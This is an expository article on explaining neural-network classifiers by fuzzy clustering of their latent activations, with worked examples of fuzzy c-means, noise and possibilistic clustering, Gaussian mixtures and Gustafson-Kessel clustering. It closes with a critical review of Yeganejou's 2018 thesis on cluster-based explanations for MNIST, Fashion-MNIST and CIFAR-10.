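# Explaining a classifier by clustering its training data in latent space

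## Latent space, clusters and levels of membership

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs into kinds of animal. Most classifiers for images and text are now neural networks, which learn from training examples rather than following rules written by a programmer. A network computes its answer through millions of multiplications and additions, hardly any of which mean anything to a person on their own, so researchers have looked for ways to summarise what happens between the input and the answer. One family of methods groups the training examples according to the numbers they produce inside the network, then explains a new input by the groups it falls in or near. The explanation depends on where in the network the numbers come from and on the rule used to group them.

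### From an input to class scores

A neural network computes in layers. The first layer takes the input as a list of numbers (for a photograph, the brightness of each pixel), multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and, in a common design, replaces a negative total with zero. It does this once for each of its units, with different weights each time. The results are the units' activations, and they serve as the input to the next layer. In symbols, a layer turns the activations $h_{\ell-1}$ of the layer before it into

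$$h_\ell = \max(0,\; W_\ell h_{\ell-1} + b_\ell),$$

where $W_\ell$ holds the weights and $b_\ell$ holds one constant for each unit. Training adjusts the weights until the network's answers mostly match the labels of the training examples. After that the weights stay as they are.

The layers between the input and the output are the hidden layers. The output layer takes the activations $h$ of the last hidden layer and computes a score for each class $k$, again as a weighted sum, $s_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$. Softmax usually converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and horse become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the network predicts "cat".

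Suppose a hidden layer has 512 units. Each input produces 512 activations there, which together specify a point in a 512-dimensional space called the layer's latent space. To project an example means to run it through the trained network and record its activation vector at the chosen layer. Projecting 50,000 training images gives a table with 50,000 rows and 512 columns. The clustering algorithm uses only this table, without the images and usually without their labels. The analyst chooses the layer. The same image has a different position in each layer's latent space and may have different neighbours.

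Why should nearness in this space mean anything? If two inputs produce identical activations at a layer, and no connection bypasses that layer, then all later layers perform the same arithmetic on the same numbers and the class scores come out the same, however different the two inputs look to a person. For inputs that are merely close, the last hidden layer allows a precise statement. The scores that two activation vectors $h$ and $h'$ produce for class $k$ can differ by at most

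$$|s_k - s'_k| \le \lVert w_k \rVert \, \lVert h - h' \rVert,$$

that is, by the length of the class's weight vector times the distance between the points. A similar bound holds for earlier layers, but it multiplies together the weights of all the layers that follow and is often too loose to be of use. The inequality also runs in one direction only. Two points far apart can have equal scores, if the step from one to the other has no effect on the weighted sums, and a short step can change the answer if it crosses the line where two classes tie. So when analysts say that nearby points are "similar to the network", they are making an assumption, one with real but partial support in the mathematics.

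### Fuzzy c-means

The best-known clustering algorithm, k-means, starts with a chosen number of centres. It assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its assigned points, and repeats these two steps until no point changes cluster. Each point then belongs to exactly one cluster.

All-or-nothing assignment works poorly for points that lie between clusters. Ferraro, Giordani and Serafini (2019) show this in *fclust*, a paper on a software package for fuzzy clustering. They ran k-means 1,000 times on a standard set of 15 points in the shape of a butterfly, with seven points in each wing and one in the body, exactly halfway between them. The wings came out the same in every run, but the body went to one cluster 560 times and to the other 440 times, with the same total error each time. If the body were an input whose classification needed explaining, the explanation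 would depend on the random start of k-means.

Fuzzy c-means gives each point a graded membership in every cluster instead. J. C. Dunn published a special case in the early 1970s and James Bezdek generalised it. Bezdek, Ehrlich and Full (1984), in *FCM*, then released a Fortran program for it, with problems in geology chiefly in mind. Let $x_1, \dots, x_N$ be the points, $v_1, \dots, v_c$ the centres, and $u_{ij}$ the membership level of point $i$ in cluster $j$. The algorithm looks for the memberships and centres that make the following sum as small as possible:

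$$J = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{c} u_{ij}^{\,m}\, \lVert x_i - v_j \rVert^2, \qquad \text{with } u_{ij} \ge 0 \text{ and } \sum_{j=1}^{c} u_{ij} = 1 \text{ for every } i.$$

Each term is a squared distance with a weight that grows with membership, so a point that belongs strongly to a distant centre adds a lot to the sum. The constraint on the right requires each point's memberships across all clusters to sum to 1. Without it, setting every membership to zero would minimise the sum. The exponent $m$, a number above 1, is the fuzzifier.

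No formula solves for memberships and centres at once, but each is easy to find when the other stays fixed. Write $D_{ij}$ for the squared distance $\lVert x_i - v_j \rVert^2$. For fixed centres each point poses its own small problem, and the method of Lagrange multipliers (the usual tool for minimising under a constraint) requires $m\,u_{ij}^{\,m-1} D_{ij}$ to have the same value for all clusters $j$. Membership must therefore be proportional to $D_{ij}^{-1/(m-1)}$, and dividing by the total makes the levels add up to one. For fixed memberships, the best position of a centre is a weighted mean. The algorithm, as the textbook chapter *Fuzzy Clustering* sets it out, goes like this:

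1. Choose the number of clusters $c$, the fuzzifier $m$ and a small tolerance $\varepsilon$, and fill in random memberships that add up to one for each point.
2. Move every centre to the weighted mean of all the points: $v_j = \dfrac{\sum_i u_{ij}^{\,m} x_i}{\sum_i u_{ij}^{\,m}}$.
3. Recompute every membership from the distances: $u_{ij} = \dfrac{D_{ij}^{-1/(m-1)}}{\sum_{l=1}^{c} D_{il}^{-1/(m-1)}}$.
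4. Go back to step 2, unless the largest change in any membership since the last round is below $\varepsilon$.

The usual tolerance is 0.001, though the chapter notes that 0.01 works well in most cases and requires much less computation. If a point lands exactly on a centre, the formula in step 3 would divide by zero, so the algorithm gives that centre a membership of 1. To describe a new input after clustering, the analyst projects it and applies step 3 once, without moving the centres.

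Step 4 guarantees only a local minimum of $J$. Another random start may lead to a different one, so practitioners run the algorithm many times and keep the best result. The result also depends on the number of clusters and the distance measure. *Fuzzy Clustering* calls the number of clusters the most important parameter. The algorithm will return $c$ clusters whether or not the data contain them, so if a network's training data are reported to form ten clusters, somebody probably chose that number. There are indices for choosing $c$, such as the Xie–Beni index, which divides the spread within clusters by the separation between centres, but different indices use different criteria for a good grouping. With ordinary Euclidean distance, the algorithm favours round clusters. In one of the chapter's examples, it imposed a circular shape on a group of points that was four times as wide as it was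 tall.

### What the fuzzifier does

Take a latent space of two dimensions, with centres at (0,0) and (4,0), and a point at (1,0). Its squared distances to the centres are 1 and 9. At $m=2$ the exponent $1/(m-1)$ is 1, and the membership in the first cluster is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 1/9} = 0.90.$$

At $m=1.5$ the exponent is 2, the 9 becomes 81, and the membership rises to 0.99. At $m=3$ the exponent is one half, the 9 becomes 3, and the membership falls to 0.75. The point, the centres and the network are the same in each case, so the figure of 90% depends on the analyst's choice of fuzzifier $m$ as well as on the input. If the centres stay fixed, changing the fuzzifier does not change the order of the memberships, and the nearest centre always gets the highest.

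As $m$ approaches 1, the memberships approach the zeros and ones of k-means. As $m$ grows without bound, every membership tends to $1/c$ and all the centres move to the mean of the whole data set, so the clusters disappear. The conventional value is 2, but it is not always suitable. When Ferraro, Giordani and Serafini clustered 30 basketball teams by their season statistics, $m=2$ left the teams with memberships close to 0.5 in both clusters, so they used 1.2 instead. In high-dimensional spaces, $m=2$ can also make the centres merge, as Tiwari and Rathore (2026) found in *Fuzzy e-Means* on most of the data sets they tried.

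### A point that resembles nothing

A point at (2,100) is equally far from both centres, so its membership levels are 0.5 and 0.5. A point at (2,0), midway between the two clusters, gets the same levels. The membership levels therefore do not distinguish the first point, which resembles neither group, from the second, which is a plausible blend of both.

The fault comes from requiring each point's memberships to sum to 1, which makes them depend only on the ratios of the point's distances to the centres, not on the size of those distances. For this reason, Ferraro and Giordani (2011), in *On possibilistic clustering with repulsion constraints for imprecise data*, suggest reading fuzzy memberships as "degrees of sharing". They also point out that an outlier can have a high membership in a cluster if it is far from that centre but much farther from the others. In the running example, the point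 (−2,0) is a mild case. It lies twice as far from the first centre as (1,0) does, on the side away from the second centre, but its squared distances of 4 and 36 give it the same membership of 0.90 in the first cluster.

This defect is a problem for someone reading an explanation, because the unfamiliar input is often the one whose classification needs explaining. It can also distort the clusters. Suppose 25 training points sit on each of the two centres and one outlier sits at (2,100). In step 2 the outlier enters each mean with weight $0.5^2 = 0.25$, and one update lifts both centres from height 0 to about 0.99.

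*Characterization and detection of noise in clustering* (Davé, 1991) addresses this by adding a noise cluster for points that belong to no other cluster. The noise cluster has no position, only a fixed distance $\delta$ to every point, so it takes a larger share of a point's membership than any real cluster does when all the real centres are farther away than $\delta$. *Robust fuzzy clustering for high-dimensional multivariate time series with outlier detection* (Ma, López-Oriona et al., 2025) gives a formula that can be used here directly. It adds the term $(\delta^2)^{-1/(m-1)}$ to the sum in the denominator of step 3. With $\delta = 4$ and $m = 2$, the point (2,100) now has a membership of 0.002 in each real cluster and 0.997 in the noise cluster. The midpoint (2,0) still has 0.44 in each real cluster, with 0.11 in the noise cluster. In the example of 51 points, the outlier now shifts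 the centres by only about one hundred-thousandth of a unit.

A later paper, *Noise clustering algorithm revisited* (1997), showed that the membership under noise clustering is the product of the ordinary fuzzy membership and a second factor that falls towards zero as a point moves away from all the centres. For the point (1,0) the product is 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.85, and for (2,100) it is 0.5 × 0.003. The first factor measures how close the input is to a cluster relative to the others, and the second shows whether it is close to any of them. An explanation that printed both factors would keep these two pieces of information separate, whereas the product alone combines them.

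The difficulty is then choosing the noise distance $\delta$. If it is too large, outliers go back into the real clusters, and if it is too small, ordinary members count as noise. Davé's rule sets $\delta^2$ to a multiple $\lambda$ of the average squared distance between points and centres. To find $\lambda$, the analyst lowers it step by step and stops just before the share of points in the noise cluster rises sharply. Ma and colleagues did this with recordings of several signals over time. No series counted as an outlier until $\lambda$ had fallen to about 0.016. The share then jumped to roughly 20% and stayed there until $\lambda$ reached about 0.0004, when it rose to nearly 100%. They chose 0.0009. *Quantile-based fuzzy C-means clustering of multivariate time series* (2021) treats a proper choice of $\delta$ as crucial, while Ma and colleagues, citing earlier work, report that results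 are generally not very sensitive to $\lambda$. Their own curve is consistent with both views, since it is flat over a wide middle range and steep at either end. *A Generalized Sparse Fuzzy Clustering Framework with Automated Cluster Cardinality Estimation Ability* (2026) still uses a hard cutoff, assigning any point beyond the noise distance entirely to the noise cluster.

Krishnapuram and Keller (1993), in *A possibilistic approach to clustering*, gave up the constraint itself. In their method each cluster judges a point on its own, and the levels need not add up to anything. The objective gains a penalty for low memberships, to rule out the solution in which all of them are zero, and the membership formula becomes

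$$u_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + (D_{ij}/\eta_j)^{1/(m-1)}}.$$

The formula uses only the distance to cluster $j$. The number $\eta_j$ sets the cluster's reach, since membership is 0.5 where the squared distance equals $\eta_j$. With $\eta = 4$ for both clusters and $m=2$, the midpoint (2,0) still gets 0.5 in both, whereas (2,100) gets 0.0004 in both. Many authors call this level of membership a typicality. One of the two tests in *Two novel outlier detection approaches based on unsupervised possibilistic and fuzzy clustering* (Cebeci, Cebeci and colleagues, 2022) labels a point an outlier if its typicality is at most 0.05 in every cluster.

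Ferraro and Giordani explain that because the clusters no longer compete for points, the minimisation splits into a separate problem for each cluster, and several centres, or even all of them, can end up on the same dense patch of data. The usual precaution is to start from the result of ordinary fuzzy c-means, but Ferraro and Giordani prefer to add a term that pushes the centres apart. A simpler option for explaining a classifier is to fit the centres by ordinary fuzzy c-means, with a noise cluster if necessary, and compute typicalities afterwards only to report them.

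### Probabilities from a Gaussian mixture

A Gaussian mixture starts from a model of how the data arose. It supposes that each point came from one of several bell-shaped clouds, where cloud $j$ has a mean $\mu_j$, a covariance matrix $\Sigma_j$ that describes its width and tilt, and a weight $\pi_j$, the share of points it supplies. Given a point $x$, the probability that it came from cloud $j$ is

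$$p(j \mid x) = \frac{\pi_j\, \mathcal{N}(x;\, \mu_j, \Sigma_j)}{\sum_l \pi_l\, \mathcal{N}(x;\, \mu_l, \Sigma_l)},$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the bell curve's density. The standard fitting procedure, expectation maximisation, looks much like fuzzy c-means. It computes these probabilities for all the points, uses them as weights to re-estimate the means, covariances and shares, and repeats.

Like fuzzy memberships, these probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and add up to one. In fuzzy c-means the analyst controls how soft the memberships are by setting $m$, whereas in a mixture the softness depends on the widths of the clouds, which the fitting procedure estimates from the data. For the point (1,0) and two round clouds of equal weight, a standard deviation of 1 gives a probability of 0.98 for the first cloud, and a standard deviation of 2 gives 0.73. Unlike a fuzzy membership, a mixture probability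 also implies a frequency that could turn out to be wrong. If the model is right, 80% of the points with probability 0.8 for a cloud came from that cloud.

Tiwari and Rathore measured how closely memberships and probabilities can agree on average. They generated points from three-dimensional mixtures with a known degree of overlap, tried several fuzzifiers, and kept the one whose average largest membership was closest to the true average largest probability. In three mixtures of 16 clusters, the true averages were 0.95, 0.85 and 0.70, and the best-matching fuzzifiers were 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5. On a simulated brain scan in which they knew the true share of each tissue at every location, the best match was 1.8. The conventional fuzzifier of 2 would have made all of these clusters look more blended than they were. Agreement on the average is a weak test, and memberships and probabilities diverge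 completely far from the cluster centres.

The table summarizes the running example, which uses $m=2$, a noise distance of 4, $\eta=4$, and a mixture of two equally weighted clouds with standard deviation 1. Each cell gives the level for the first cluster, then the second.

| Point | Fuzzy c-means | With noise cluster | Possibilistic | Gaussian mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.85, 0.09 (noise 0.05) | 0.80, 0.31 | 0.98, 0.02 |
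| (2,0) | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.44, 0.44 (noise 0.11) | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| (2,100) | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.002, 0.002 (noise 0.997) | 0.0004, 0.0004 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| (1,100) | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.002, 0.002 (noise 0.997) | 0.0004, 0.0004 | 0.98, 0.02 |

Fuzzy membership depends on the ratio of the two squared distances, which is almost 1 in the last row because (1,100) is so far from both clouds. The mixture probability depends instead on their difference, which is still 8, as it was for (1,0). A mixture can therefore assign a point to one cloud with a probability close to 1 even when neither cloud would plausibly have produced it. The denominator of the formula can be used to detect such points, because it is the density of the data at $x$ and is practically zero at (1,100), but an explanation that prints only the probabilities omits this warning.

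### Centres and medoids

A clustering also needs a way to represent each cluster. Ester, in lecture notes for a course at Simon Fraser University, lists the options as the cluster's mean, a point selected from its members, and a probability density. K-means and fuzzy c-means use a mean, and a Gaussian mixture uses a density. A selected member is a medoid, the real example with the smallest average distance to the other members. Ferraro, Giordani and Serafini describe a package that includes fuzzy medoid clustering, with and without a noise cluster.

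A cluster centre in latent space is an average of activation vectors, and there may be no input that would produce it. For instance, where a layer sets negative totals to zero, each example typically leaves many units at exactly zero, but these units differ between examples, so the average of a few hundred examples may have hardly any zeros. An analyst who wants a picture of the centre therefore has to find the training example nearest to it or construct an artificial input. A medoid is itself a training example, so its picture is already available. It also resists outliers better. The numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 90, for example, have a mean of 20, which is near none of them, and a medoid of 3. But a medoid is one particular photograph with its own background, lighting and accidents, and a reader can easily mistake an incidental detail for what defines the cluster.

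### Judging and reading an explanation

Some methods use clusters to build a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the network and that people examine in its place. A surrogate might assign each input to its nearest cluster and answer with the most common class there. Surrogates are judged by their fidelity, the share of inputs on which they give the same answer as the network, right or wrong. A more accurate surrogate can have lower fidelity. Suppose a network labels 90 of 100 inputs correctly in a task with two classes. One surrogate agrees with it on 95 of them, including 8 of its 10 mistakes, and so gets 89 right. Another gets 92 right but agrees with the network on only 86. High fidelity also doesn't guarantee a useful explanation. If the network answers "healthy" for 95% of patients, a surrogate that answers "healthy" for everybody has a fidelity of 95% but explains nothing. Even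 a surrogate that matches every answer may compute its answers differently from the network.

Other methods use relevance scores, which measure how much each input feature or hidden unit contributed to an output, according to some attribution method. In the output layer, the class score is $w_k \cdot h + b_k$, so a natural relevance score for unit $i$ is its weight times its activation. A unit with activation 3 and weight 0.5 adds 1.5 to the score for "cat". Contributions from further back pass through several layers and no longer separate cleanly, and different attribution methods divide them up by different rules. The relevance scores for one input form a list of numbers, so an analyst can cluster them just as well as activations.

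Explanations by clustering therefore differ in what they cluster, how they compute membership and what they show the reader. They may cluster the activations of one layer or several, or relevance scores, and this choice determines which part of the computation the groups can reflect. A level of 0.9 from fuzzy c-means, a typicality and a mixture probability mean different things, and each depends on settings such as the fuzzifier, the noise distance or the shape of the clusters. The same clustering can be presented as a table of membership levels, a handful of training images, a rule in words or a heat map over the input, and these can lead readers to quite different conclusions about the network.

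## Fuzzy c-means on the features of an image classifier

*Interpretable Deep Convolutional Fuzzy Networks*, Yeganejou's 2018 master's thesis at the University of Alberta, combined fuzzy clustering with a deep network to classify images. Few researchers had combined the two before. Yeganejou trained a network and replaced its last layers with a set of labelled clusters, hoping that people would find the clusters easier to understand. He and his supervisor, Scott Dick, also presented systems of this kind in conference papers in 2018 and 2019, and published a journal article with James Miller in 2020.

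### From an image to a cluster label

The main example in the thesis is MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, each a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels. The network follows LeNet, an early design for reading handwriting, and begins with convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights across the image and computes a weighted sum at every position. The result is a feature map, which shows where a certain pattern, such as a vertical edge, occurs.

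The network's layer C1 uses six grids of 5 by 5 weights and so produces six feature maps. Layer S2 keeps only the largest value in each small block, which shrinks the maps to 14 by 14. Layer C3 then computes 16 new maps from them. Each map has 196 values, so an image has 16 × 196 = 3,136 activations at C3. After C3 the path divides. In the network itself, the activations go through another shrinking layer, S4, then a dense layer, in which every unit receives all the activations of the layer before, and finally an output layer with ten class scores and softmax. The fuzzy classifier takes the activations at C3 and uses none of these later layers. Building and using it takes six steps:

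1. Train the whole network, including the layers after C3, on 10,000 images drawn at random from the 60,000 that MNIST sets aside for training. The smaller number saves computing time.
2. Pass the 10,000 images through the trained network and copy their activations at C3.
3. Drop redundant feature maps, always whole maps, and compress the remaining values into fewer dimensions. Yeganejou used either principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, or UMAP, a newer method that tries to keep neighbouring points together.
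4. Cluster the compressed points, usually into 10 or 100 clusters.
5. Assign each training image to the cluster in which it has the highest membership, and label each cluster with the most common class among its images. A cluster with 20 triangles, 6 squares and 3 circles gets the label "triangle".
6. For a new image, compute and compress the activations in the same way, find the cluster with the highest membership, and answer with that cluster's label.

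Steps 5 and 6 are a version of Rocchio's algorithm, from document retrieval research. They also discard most of the fuzziness in the clustering. Since the nearest centre always has the highest membership in fuzzy c-means, the finished classifier simply gives each image the label of its nearest centre. Graded memberships affect where clustering places the centres, but an image with memberships of 0.51 and 0.49 gets the same label as one with 0.99 and 0.01.

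The older *Fuzzy Relational Classifier Trained by Fuzzy Clustering* (Setnes and Babuška, 1999) kept the membership grades. It also clustered the data without using the labels, but then computed a link between 0 and 1 for every pair of cluster and class. A link starts at 1, and each training example from outside the class lowers it to $1-u$, where $u$ is the example's membership in the cluster, unless the link is already lower. To score a class for a new point, the method adds the point's membership in each cluster to that cluster's link with the class and subtracts 1, treating negative results as 0. The largest result is the score for the class. Suppose a point has a membership of 0.45 in a cluster with a link of 0.55 to class B, and 0.40 in a cluster with a link of 0.90 to class A. If no other links matter, B scores 0 and A scores 0.30, although the nearest centre belongs to B.

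Setnes and Babuška give an example of this kind with artificial data, in which the nearest labelled centre gives the wrong class and their method gives the right one. Their method also did better overall than the nearest labelled centre at telling four cows apart by their calls, over 50 random splits of the recordings. However, a single mislabelled example close to a centre can cut a link almost to zero. Still, the method shows that membership levels can contribute to the answer, which they do not in Yeganejou's classifier.

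### Gustafson-Kessel clustering

Fuzzy c-means favours round clusters, but ordinary training does not force the classes in a hidden layer to be round. For instance, if handwritten 1s differ mostly in slant, their activations might form a long, thin cloud. Covering that cloud would take several round clusters. With only one, points at the ends may belong more to neighbouring clusters.

Donald Gustafson and William Kessel published an algorithm in 1979 that gives each cluster its own measure of distance. The squared distance from point $x_i$ to centre $v_j$ becomes

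$$D_{ij} = (x_i - v_j)^{\top} A_j\, (x_i - v_j),$$

where the matrix $A_j$ determines how much a step in each direction counts. If $A_j$ is the identity matrix, this is the ordinary squared distance. The algorithm minimises the same weighted sum of squared distances as fuzzy c-means, but now over the matrices as well as the centres and memberships. Without a further rule it could shrink every $A_j$ towards zero, which would make all the distances vanish. It therefore holds the determinant of $A_j$ at a constant $\rho_j$, often 1. This fixes the cluster's volume, so a cluster can grow longer in one direction only by becoming thinner in another.

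To find the best matrix, the algorithm first measures how the points scatter around the centre:

$$S_j = \sum_i u_{ij}^{\,m}\,(x_i - v_j)(x_i - v_j)^{\top}.$$

Cluster $j$ contributes $\operatorname{tr}(A_j S_j)$ to the total sum. Minimising this with a Lagrange multiplier for the determinant gives an $A_j$ proportional to the inverse of $S_j$, and the determinant then settles the scale:

$$A_j = (\rho_j \det S_j)^{1/p}\, S_j^{-1},$$

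with $p$ for the number of dimensions. Because of the inverse, a step in a direction where the cluster is wide adds little to the distance, and a step in a direction where it is narrow adds a lot. Each round of the algorithm updates the centres, then these matrices, then the memberships.

In a two-dimensional example, a wide cluster centred at (0,0) spreads four times as far horizontally as vertically, and a tall cluster centred at (6,0) spreads four times as far vertically as horizontally. A point at (4,0) has squared Euclidean distances of 16 to the wide cluster's centre and 4 to the tall cluster's centre. With a fuzzifier of 2, fuzzy c-means gives it a membership of 0.2 in the wide cluster and 0.8 in the tall one. With $\rho_j = 1$, the Gustafson-Kessel matrix has diagonal entries of 1/4 and 4 for the wide cluster, and 4 and 1/4 for the tall one. The squared distances become 4 and 16,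 so the memberships swap to 0.8 and 0.2. Since steps 5 and 6 use only the highest membership, the shape of the clusters can change the predicted class.

The extra flexibility requires more computation and more data. In the full 3,136 dimensions of C3, each cluster's matrix would have nearly five million distinct entries, and the algorithm would have to invert it in every round. Yeganejou gives computing time as the reason for compressing the activations first. Another reason to compress them is that 10,000 images are far too few to estimate so many entries well.

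### Accuracy

Yeganejou also tested the system on Fashion-MNIST, which contains greyscale images of clothes in ten classes, and on CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. For CIFAR-10 he used a larger network, with dense layers of 384 and 192 units. The table gives the percentage accuracy on each data set's 10,000 test images. "Activations" means clustering the network's features, and "pixels" means clustering the original images in the same way.

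| Classifier | Clusters | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network itself | – | 97.87 | 86.51 | 80.7 |
| Fuzzy c-means, activations | 10 | 87.63 | 64.93 | 49.04 |
| Fuzzy c-means, activations | 100 | 96.92 | 79.69 | 59.29 |
| Gustafson-Kessel, activations | 10 | 96.97 | 74.33 | 74.07 |
| Gustafson-Kessel, activations | 100 | 97.36 | 81.71 | 72.05 |
| Fuzzy c-means, pixels | 10 | – | 58.06 | 22.66 |
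| Fuzzy c-means, pixels | 100 | 84.48 | 74.24 | – |
| Gustafson-Kessel, pixels | 10 | 70.92 | 53.8 | 28.59 |
| Gustafson-Kessel, pixels | 100 | 81.61 | 73.1 | – |

These numbers come from the tables in the thesis. The running text instead gives 67.98% for Gustafson-Kessel on CIFAR-10 and swaps the two algorithms' results for 100 clusters on Fashion-MNIST.

Clustering works much better on activations than on pixels. On MNIST, 100 fuzzy c-means clusters reach 84.48% on pixels and 96.92% on activations. On CIFAR-10, ten Gustafson-Kessel clusters reach 28.59% on pixels and 74.07% on activations. The clustering algorithm never uses the class labels, so the groups it finds must already be present in the activations. This is good evidence that training has separated the classes by the layer where the clustering is done, and any explanation by clusters depends on that separation.

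Cluster shape matters most when there are few clusters. On the MNIST activations, ten Gustafson-Kessel clusters, which can stretch, do as well as 100 round ones. The method can predict a class only if that class is the most common one in at least one cluster, so missing a digit would lower accuracy by about ten percentage points. The ten clusters reach 96.97% accuracy, so each digit must have had its own. On CIFAR-10, letting ten clusters stretch raises accuracy by 25 points. On the pixels of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, however, round clusters do slightly better, so stretching seems to help mainly where the classes already form separate clouds.

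More clusters usually help, but the Gustafson-Kessel result on CIFAR-10 falls by two points between 10 and 100 clusters. Perhaps 100 clusters leave too few images in each to estimate its shape. Chance may also contribute, since the result depends on a random start and the thesis reports only one figure for each setting, with no spread over repeated runs. Other small differences in the table, such as the 0.39 points between 10 and 100 Gustafson-Kessel clusters on MNIST, may also be due to chance.

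None of the cluster classifiers matches the network it came from. The best of them falls short by 0.51 points on MNIST, 4.80 on Fashion-MNIST and 6.63 on CIFAR-10.

### Medoids and saliency maps

Yeganejou represents each cluster by its medoid, which is a real image, because the cluster's centre is only a list of compressed activations and a label such as "cluster 4, mostly sevens" does not explain what puts an image into that cluster. He adds a saliency map, a heat map showing which pixels contributed most to the classification, and treats the medoid and its map together as the explanation of the whole cluster.

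He made the maps in three ways. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides an output score among the pixels, working backwards one layer at a time, and deep Taylor decomposition is a closely related method. Guided backpropagation starts from the gradient of the score, which measures how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly. It then removes negative signals at each hidden unit on the way back to the image. In the resulting map, white marks pixels that should be bright for the class, black marks pixels that should be dark, and grey marks pixels with little effect.

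All ten MNIST medoids are easy to recognise as digits. For the medoid of 1, the three methods highlight an upright line and its edges. For the medoid of 8, they weight the left half of the digit more than the right. Yeganejou suggests this is because several other digits, such as 3 and 5, share the curves on the right, and few share those on the left.

He then passed the medoids through the network's final layers to check that they were good representatives. The table below gives each medoid's three highest class scores before softmax, and the probability softmax assigns to the correct digit.

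| Medoid of | Score for the correct digit | Second-highest score | Third-highest score | Probability of the correct digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | 5.68 (for 6) | 3.95 (for 5) | 1.000 |
| 1 | 9.04 | 2.76 (for 8) | 1.47 (for 7) | 0.997 |
| 2 | 12.84 | 4.54 (for 3) | 3.31 (for 8) | 1.000 |
| 3 | 17.81 | 10.97 (for 5) | 2.98 (for 2) | 0.999 |
| 4 | 10.43 | 2.65 (for 9) | 2.57 (for 7) | 0.999 |
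| 5 | 13.24 | 5.74 (for 3) | 3.57 (for 8) | 0.999 |
| 6 | 12.46 | 2.69 (for 0) | 1.22 (for 2) | 1.000 |
| 7 | 11.57 | 3.87 (for 2) | 3.76 (for 9) | 0.999 |
| 8 | 14.34 | 3.28 (for 2) | 2.93 (for 3) | 1.000 |
| 9 | 7.02 | 4.25 (for 7) | 3.95 (for 8) | 0.882 |

The correct class has the highest score in every row. The second-highest scores often make sense to a human reader. For example, the medoid of 3 has its second-highest score for 5, the medoid of 5 for 3, and the medoid of 4 for 9. After softmax, nine of the ten medoids have a probability of at least 0.997 for their own class. The medoid of 3 has a score of 10.97 for 5, but its score for 3 is 6.84 higher, which makes 3 more than 900 times as probable as 5.

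The network classifies the medoid of 9 with lower confidence than any other medoid, giving it only 0.88 for 9, about 0.06 for 7 and 0.04 for 8. This medoid is the most central member of its cluster, so at least in this case, an image can be typical of its cluster without being easy for the network to classify.

The high probabilities for the other nine are weaker evidence than they look. A network that classifies 97.87% of test digits correctly probably assigns most clearly written zeros a probability close to 1, so a zero chosen at random might have done as well as the medoid. Comparing each medoid's score with the average for its class would have tested this.

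To explain why 7 came second for the medoid of 9, Yeganejou points out that many 7s in the training data have a small tail at the top left. He altered 12 of the 784 pixels in one of these by hand, turning it into a recognisable 9. This shows how similar the two digits can look to a person. He does not report whether the network's classification also changed or whether the image moved to a different cluster, and either result would have revealed more about the classifier.

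He also uses the medoids to explain mistakes. In one example, the network classified a 7 as a 2. The 7 had a bar across its stem, and the saliency maps for the image give the most weight to the middle, where the bar is. In the guided backpropagation map for the medoid of 2, the most important region is the horizontal tail at the bottom, while the maps for the medoid of 7 emphasise the corner between the top line and the stem. Yeganejou concludes that the network confused the bar with the tail of a 2 because it had not learned that a 7 can have a bar. The score table is consistent with this, since 2 has the second-highest score for the medoid of 7, though 9 scores almost as high.

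The explanation is plausible, but Yeganejou chose the examples himself and knew both the correct class and the network's answer when he compared the maps. The network's 213 mistakes on the test set were enough for a stricter test. Someone who did not know the network's answers could have compared each misclassified image's map with the ten medoid maps and guessed the network's answer. The share of correct guesses would have measured how much the medoids explain.

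Medoids also do not show the shape of a cluster. With Gustafson-Kessel clustering, a person has to look at only ten medoids instead of 100 for about the same accuracy on MNIST, but the clusters achieve this through their matrices, which the medoid images do not show. Two images may be at the same Euclidean distance from a medoid and still have very different memberships, because one differs from it in a direction where the cluster is wide and the other in a direction where it is narrow.

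### Two classifiers after C3

The medoids come from the clusters, but the class scores and mistakes in these examples come from the network's final layers. The cluster-based classifier and the network are two different classifiers that share the layers up to C3. Using the clusters to explain the network's answers assumes that both treat images in much the same way after C3.

There are reasons to doubt this. The clustering uses compressed activations from selected feature maps, while the network's later layers receive all 16 maps. Principal component analysis keeps the directions with the most variation, but the dense layer may rely on a direction with little variation. C3 is several layers before the class scores, so two images can be close together there and still be classified differently.

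Yeganejou compared the two classifiers' accuracy but did not measure the clusters' fidelity to the network. On MNIST, the network made 213 mistakes and the ten Gustafson-Kessel clusters made 303. If the clusters repeated all of the network's mistakes, with the same wrong answers, the two would disagree on only 90 images. If the two never made a mistake on the same image, they would disagree on 516. The accuracy figures therefore only place fidelity between 94.8% and 99.1%. This range leaves open whether the clusters reproduced all of the network's mistakes or none of them, which matters because the thesis uses the medoids to explain those mistakes. For the 7 with a bar, Yeganejou gives the network's answer but not the image's memberships.

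The range is wider on the harder data sets. Fidelity could be anywhere from 68.2% to 95.2% for the 100 Gustafson-Kessel clusters on Fashion-MNIST, and from 54.8% to 93.4% for the ten clusters on CIFAR-10. Yeganejou could have measured it just by counting the test images on which the clusters and the network gave the same answer. To make the clusters a proper surrogate, Yeganejou could also have labelled each one with the network's most common answer instead of the most common true class.

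He could reply that the clusters are meant to replace the network's last layers. The combined system would then give the clusters' answer, so an image would count as a 7 because its highest membership is in a cluster labelled "7", and agreement with the discarded layers would no longer matter. But the saliency maps would then have to show which pixels raised the membership in the chosen cluster, and the examples of mistakes would have to be the clusters' own. The features would also remain as hard to interpret as before, because the convolutional layers are unchanged.

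Yeganejou starts his case for accepting lower accuracy with research on how people use automated advice. He argues that users will not rely on a model whose answers nobody can explain, and that acting on such answers blindly could be catastrophic in diagnosing patients or detecting terrorists. An explanation would also let experts check a model for bias, help them choose between equally accurate models, and meet the European Union's rules on automated decisions. On this view, a classifier that people can check may be more useful than a slightly more accurate one that they cannot.

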